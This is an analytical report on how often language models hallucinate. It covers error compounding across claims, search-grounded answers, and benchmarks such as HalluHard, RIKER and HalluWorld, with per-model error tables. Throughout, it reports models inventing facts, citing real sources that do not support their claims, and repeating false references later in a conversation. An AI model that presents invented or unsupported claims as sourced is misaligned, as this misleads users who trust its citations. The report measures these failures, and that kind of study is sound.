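The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Independent results also show improvement, with Astra and Argon both doing much better on AA-Omniscience than the models of 2025. But neither a hard quiz nor an internal benchmark measures how often people get false answers to the questions they actually ask. Measuring that would require checking the claims in a representative sample of real conversations.

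### How small error rates add up

An AA-Omniscience question has a single short answer, while a biography or a market report may contain dozens of claims. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per claim, 50 claims contain at least one error about 39% of the time. The table gives this probability for other error rates and numbers of claims.

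| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

For 19 out of 20 answers to be entirely correct when each contains 50 claims, a model would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per claim. The percentages from AA-Omniscience can't be used as *e*, because most claims in an ordinary answer are much easier than the questions on that test.

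The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, which is doubtful. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it will probably get the birthplace, employer and dates all wrong. Models are also weaker in some subjects than in others. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. An answer about a weak subject is likely to contain several errors, while one about a strong subject may contain none.

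Suppose nine in ten answers are about subjects the model knows perfectly, and the rest are about subjects where 10% of its claims are false. The average error rate is still 1% per claim. But only about 10% of answers with 50 claims would contain an error, with an average of five errors each, compared with 39% if every claim independently had a 1% chance of being false.

Errors could also be spread more evenly across answers than they would be by chance, for example if every biography includes one obscure detail that the model tends to invent. If 1% of claims are false, an answer with 50 claims contains half an error on average, however the errors are distributed. The share of answers with at least one error can therefore be anywhere from 1%, if every claim in those answers is false, to 50%, if no answer has more than one error.

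If the errors cluster in certain subjects, a developer can remove many of them by having the model decline questions on those subjects, with little effect on its other answers. If they are scattered, the model has to recognise the one doubtful claim among 50, or the reader has to check them all.

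## Error rates when models are given documents or web search

A model with a search engine could look up many of the facts that AA-Omniscience tests. Grounding answers in search results removes many errors, but it adds steps that can fail. The system has to find a page that contains the answer. The model then has to read the page correctly, follow it over a conflicting association from training, and add nothing the page doesn't support. If no page contains the answer, the model has to detect this and report it to the user.

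### Finding a page with the answer

Search works very well for simple factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right with web search. The two OpenAI models compared earlier got less than a quarter right from memory. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions may contain errors, so there is little room for improvement.

Search is less useful when the results disagree. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. For the hardest set, Pham and colleagues chose questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost always get wrong, so the near-zero scores don't measure how often ordinary searches fail. But *SEALQA* does test whether a model can decide which page to believe, which SimpleQA rarely does.

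A model that decides when to search can also fail by not searching. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and to make up an answer when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could switch off a refusal. The same slight familiarity might stop a model from searching when it most needs to, but the experiment measured only whether models answered or abstained.

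### When the documents lack the answer

Suppose a user asks for a company's 2024 profit and the search returns only its 2023 report. A careful model would abstain and reply that the report doesn't cover 2024. Some evidence suggests that models abstain less often when given documents. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the Llama model trained with R-Tuning abstained on about 47% of questions without documents but only 11% with them. With documents, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The version trained with TruthRL also abstained less with documents, but it gave slightly fewer wrong answers.

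These averages combine questions whose documents contained the answer with questions whose documents did not, so they can't show that incomplete documents cause the extra guessing. To test that, researchers could ask each question with no document, an incomplete one and a complete one, and count how often the model abstains in each case.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a test that includes questions about facts missing from the documents. Roig starts with a database of invented facts, such as who leases a property to whom and for how much, and a program turns these into leases. The database also records which clauses each lease lacks, so a program can mark the answers without a human or a language model as judge. In most tests of this kind, people work out the right answers from existing documents. Roig can also generate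 new documents for each test, so models cannot have memorised them.

Roig tested more than 30 models and concluded that finding facts and refusing to invent them are separate abilities, so a model can be excellent at extracting facts from a document and still make up facts that the document lacks. For several models, hallucination rates rose above 70%. A company that chooses a model only for its skill at finding facts may therefore get one that also makes them up.

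Some newer models do very well on a narrower test. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a figure that a long document does not contain. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result may not be comparable with the others. An analyst firm both designed and ran the test, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight, but the gap between failure rates of 2% and 19% is large enough to matter.

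### Reading what the text contains

The best models now almost always find an answer if it is in a short, clear text. Much of the evidence comes from *HalluWorld*, in which Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) turned their idea of a "reference world" into a test. A program keeps a complete record of a simulated world, gives the model a description of part of it, and checks the model's answers against the record. One version has 839 questions about a grid of rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. The table gives error rates for two strong models and an older, smaller one.

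| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fact from the current description | 0.4% | 3.7% | 34.9% |
| Recall a fact from earlier descriptions | 5.9% | 3.8% | 39.0% |
| Predict the effect of an action | 25.3% | 20.1% | 30.9% |
| Recognise that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Combine evidence from several places | 2.7% | 4.6% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.5 hardly ever misread what it was given, while GPT-4o mini did so about a third of the time. The difference was much smaller when the models had to predict an effect, such as what happens after someone steps on a pressure plate. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on these predictions was 25.2% with extended thinking and 20.1% without it.

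Researchers disagree about whether a wrong prediction of this kind is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count any claim that contradicts the reference world as one, while Fan and colleagues treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem. Readers of documents need both to find facts and to reason from them. For example, a lease may give the date of a tenant's notice and the length of the notice period, but leave the reader to work out when the tenant must leave.

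The format of the text also affects how accurately a model uses it. When Liu and colleagues replaced a structured list of objects with a map made of keyboard characters, GPT-4o mini's error rate rose from 18.8% to 39.5%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.1% to 3.1%. One task, which required the model to rotate the layout in its answer, became almost impossible for every model given only the map.

A more realistic version of the test uses records of an AI agent doing software tasks. Each record contains roughly 30,000 to 60,000 characters of commands and output, and the model has to answer questions about it. An agent with the full list of files might find a configuration file correctly, but with only part of the list it might invent a path or repeat a different one from an old log. Liu and colleagues found that models struggled to judge when to abstain on this version, although the best models rarely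 had this problem in the grid. The longer, messier text may be one reason, and another may be that they kept only questions rated as difficult.

Length is a clearer problem in RIKER. The best models got more than 80% of answers right when given documents totaling 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or about 24,000 English words. Accuracy fell considerably at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and Roig concludes that many models can't make good use of the full length their developers advertise. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models made up more answers, because a model can also fail by saying it can't find a fact that is in the documents.

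Earlier tests made long documents look easier to search than they are. Researchers commonly hide one unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Roig notes that the sentence stands out because it differs from the text around it. In a collection of leases, by contrast, every document contains names, dates and rents that a model could mistake for the right ones.

Questions that draw on several documents are harder still. One of Roig's examples is a question about the total monthly rent from all the leases that one owner has in a given month. The model has to find every relevant lease, exclude the others and add up the amounts. If it handles each of 12 leases correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the total will be right only about 69% of the time.

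Retrieving more pages raises the chance that the right one is among them, but it also gives the model more text to misread. Roig cites earlier research in which adding irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems cut performance by up to 65%.

### When a familiar association overrides the evidence

A model may read a fact correctly and still give an answer that contradicts it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

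Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with a tempting option that the facts in the question rule out. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of them, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The models had no access to documents or web search, but they didn't need either because the decisive facts were in the question.

A second test asks which of two scientists fits a description. Most of the description fits both, but one fact rules out one of them. For example, the description might say that a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model may still choose Einstein because his name appears so often with special relativity. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Hu and colleagues also asked about the relevant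 facts separately. Models often answered correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so missing knowledge can't explain all the errors.

Their theory attributes such errors to how often associations occur in the training data. Let *f*₁ be the frequency of the association behind the wrong answer, and *f*₂ the frequency of the one behind the right answer. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the probabilities that following each association produces its answer. Under their assumptions,

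P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (*f*₁ / *f*₂) × (*c*₁ / *c*₂).

The symbol ≳ means "at least approximately". If the wrong association is nine times as common as the right one and *c*₁ equals *c*₂, the model will give the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

The theory's main weakness is its assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two candidates. This comes close to assuming the error the theory is meant to explain. If models always behaved this way, a decisive fact in the prompt would never help. Gemini's 3.6% error rate suggests that such facts usually help. Hu and colleagues recognise this limit and say that a model may avoid the error if its training data included the two associations together, because it can then learn which one matters in a given context.

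The percentages don't carry over directly to answers based on documents, because Hu and colleagues designed the questions to induce errors. But the mechanism could affect those answers too. For example, a model given a news report that a company has replaced a famous chief executive might still name the previous one, because thousands of older pages do.

Conflicts can also arise between two parts of the text. In some levels of the grid test, a notice board contradicts what the model has observed. The test's rules treat the observation as correct, but Liu and colleagues found that models consistently relied on the notice. A model that relies on written claims over direct evidence could be misled by a web page that misdescribes a set of figures, even if the page includes them.

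### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, tests the whole process from finding sources to writing an answer. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of leading AI legal research tools. Half the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half papers with more than 1,000.

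After the model answers the opening question, another language model writes two follow-up questions, one at a time, based on the conversation. Each conversation therefore has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, an automated judge checks the claims in four steps:

1. It extracts individual claims together with the sources cited for them.
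2. It searches the web for each source, in up to five rounds, and can open full web pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check in the last step. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have passed this claim.

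Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks at each answer as a whole. An answer fails if it tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist, import something that doesn't exist, or call a made-up function.

Because checking every claim would have been expensive, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions for each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. They used all 200 programming questions. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

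| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the benefit varied greatly by subject and was largest for research papers and medical guidelines. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, though both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The averages also mix two units, because the programming rates are calculated per answer and the others per claim.

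For research papers, Fan and colleagues report false references and unsupported claims separately. With search, Claude's false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and claims unsupported by their cited source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two groups overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the false references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misstate what it contains.

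| Result for research papers | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| No fault found | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the false references but hardly changed the share of claims in the middle row. More of its claims cited real sources, but about half of those claims went beyond what the source supported. This error can be harder to notice than an invented paper because the link works and the title looks right.

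Part of the problem may be that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that sees only an abstract or a search excerpt may fill in details about the rest of the paper. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopaedic pages much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains the difference between the two models. Claude's lower rate may reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading.

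More reasoning did not consistently reduce hallucinations. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. At higher settings, both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

A true claim can count as a hallucination in these rates if its citation has the wrong page number or year, or if the source supports it only in part, so the rates are not shares of false statements. They can also leave out unsupported claims, because the judge extracts only claims that have a citation and doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem prevents it from opening the source.

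The judge also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. If all its mistakes about support went in one direction, a measured rate of 30% could be off by up to 12 percentage points. The two students agreed with each other on only 92.5% of the support decisions, so some of these cases are hard to judge.

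Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and newer models may do better. Each company's newer or larger models usually had lower error rates. For example, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without reasoning or search, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Errors that return later in the conversation

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far, including any false references.

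To test this explanation, they counted how many of the false references in first answers about research appeared again later. Without web search, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

Some errors carry over, but for most of the models the repeats seem too few to explain the whole rise. A model could also build on a false claim without repeating its reference. The rate may also rise because follow-up questions ask for finer details than opening questions. In programming, where the rate fell over the conversation, Fan and colleagues suggest that the follow-ups became easier. Those conversations often began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the false references before asking the next question and checking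 whether later errors become less common.

### Why short summaries give lower rates

Models look much more reliable on summarisation tests, in which a model summarises a document and a grader looks for statements that the document doesn't support. Vectara, a company that runs a well-known ranking based on such tests, replaced its original documents with a more demanding set because so many models had scored near the top that the old test could no longer distinguish them.

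Low error rates on such a test can be accurate without contradicting HalluHard. The model doesn't have to search, the document always contains enough material for a summary, and the model can leave out any passage that is hard to interpret. A model asked what a particular guideline recommends for a particular group of patients can't choose what to cover. If it can't find the recommendation, it has to abstain or make something up.

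Error rates also depend on the topic. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the hallucination rate of the GPT-5 family can be as low as about 1% even without web search. HalluHard deliberately includes obscure papers and detailed guidelines. A researcher asking about the methods of a little-known paper may therefore see rates close to those in the table, but someone asking about a famous event should expect far fewer errors.

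News assistants fall between these cases. They have to search, and the facts change daily, but most news questions are less specialised than those in HalluHard. The European Broadcasting Union found major accuracy issues in a fifth of answers. If each answer made ten claims and the errors were independent, that would correspond to an error rate of about 2% per claim.

In HalluHard, 29.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims about research papers failed even with search. By the same arithmetic, if an answer had five such claims and failures were independent, only about 17% of answers would have no failures. Failures probably cluster, so the share may be higher. HalluHard's standard is also stricter, because it counts partly supported claims as failures.

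A developer's own test may also give a more favourable picture than everyday use. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's model came first on a test of factual accuracy that Google designed, though Google took precautions such as keeping some questions private and accepting models from other companies. The article also warns that journalists work under time pressure and with messier material than such tests include.

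### Checking claims before the user reads them

An assistant could run a check like HalluHard's on its own draft and remove any claim that its source doesn't support. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 70 of which are sound, and the checker is right 88% of the time on both sound and unsound claims. It would remove about 8 of the 70 sound claims and miss about 4 of the 30 unsound ones. The error rate among the claims that reach the user would fall from 30% to between 5% and 6%.

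That is a better tradeoff than the one estimated earlier for answers from memory, where removing most of the wrong answers also removed more than half of the right ones. The checker has an advantage because it can compare a claim with a text, while a model answering from memory can rely only on its own uncertainty. The 88% figure is only illustrative, since it comes from one subject and a small number of claims, and the checker might do worse on the claims that models most often get wrong.

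The check also can't detect when a source is wrong. It takes time and money, since the judge may have to run several searches and read long documents for each claim. Fan and colleagues report that their judge costs about a third as much as having an OpenAI model search the web and check the claims, and takes about as long.
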